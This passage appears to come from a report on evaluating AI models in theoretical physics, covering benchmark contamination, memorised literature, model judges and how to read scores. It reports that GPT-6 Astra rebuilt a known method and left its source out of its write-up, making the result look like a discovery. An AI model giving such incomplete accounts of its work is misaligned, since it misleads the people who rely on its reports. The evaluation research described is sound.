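Without web search, Astra still solved 46 physics problems, many of which depend on formulas from papers it couldn't open. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the literature. Memorising formulas is harmless here, since physicists do it too, but a memorised solution would spoil the test, which is why the problems were new. This protection isn't perfect, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, and a developer might have obtained the material that way.

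Prior exposure to a method can make a model's score misleading, as happened in a test by Epoch AI. By the time the test was ready, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, and it searched the code for the method's abbreviation. Its write-up didn't mention where the idea came from, so someone who saw only the score would have taken the result for a discovery. The newer models still fell short of the original result, so exposure to the method wasn't enough to match it.

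The TheoPhysEval problems are no longer secret now that they have been published, and one solution has already appeared in print, so next year's scores on them will be harder to interpret. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of theoretical physics, will add dated tasks from newly published research, so readers can compare a model's results on papers from before and after its training. However, new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the score doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the model.

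### The case for and against model judges

A model judge can grade thousands of reports overnight, while for long texts the realistic alternative is often a few expert opinions. It can also match answers that are worded differently but mean the same thing. The audit by Ansari and colleagues found that most of the errors on two benchmarks with rule-based graders were grading errors. On a third benchmark, whose grader also used a model, only 3 of 22 cases were grading errors.

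However, model judges make mistakes that vary from one judge to the next, as earlier sections showed for both citations and integrity. They may also lack the knowledge to see what matters most. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received AI reviews of their drafts throughout the projects. The reviews raised many of the authors' main objections but mixed them with lots of minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. The internal reviewer never accepted a draft, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

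Chandra and colleagues made every answer a number so that no judge was needed. When a problem called for a formula, they supplied values to plug in. This removes the judge as a source of error but introduces other errors. Two questions left a convention unspecified, so the key had to allow more than one answer, and the problem about the curve didn't convert well to a numerical answer.

A model judge is most reliable when it has a narrow question and something to compare the output with, such as a reference solution or a specialist's notes. I'd give much less weight to a model's opinion of whether a paper is important.

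### Choosing an evaluation and reading its score

The most useful evaluation depends on the task. For a calculation with a definite answer, a recent test with an answer key is a good guide. For a literature review, the scientist needs measures of both search recall and citation support, since a rubric score can be high even when either is poor. For handing over a whole project, the relevant evaluations are those in which experts judged the finished work, though this evidence is likely to be limited.

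The next question is whether anyone has examined the test itself. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on Epoch AI's latest reviews of eight benchmarks. Epoch AI verified one, found three flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published.

Other details can change the meaning of a score completely:

- the date, and which version of the model took the test
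- whether the agent could search the web
- how many attempts it had, and whether the score is an average or the best of them
- whether people selected the outputs
- whether a partly correct answer earns credit

Published tests tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, which real work often isn't. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) therefore tested models on tasks from their own organisation, such as planning a research project, and held the models to the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent.

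A research group can do the same on a small scale by giving the agent a question the group has answered but not yet published, along with the usual data and tools, and having the person who did the work grade the result. One or two questions won't give a reliable percentage, but they will show what kinds of mistakes the agent makes in that field. The group should first make sure that the provider won't train on the material, or the question may be useless for testing the next model.
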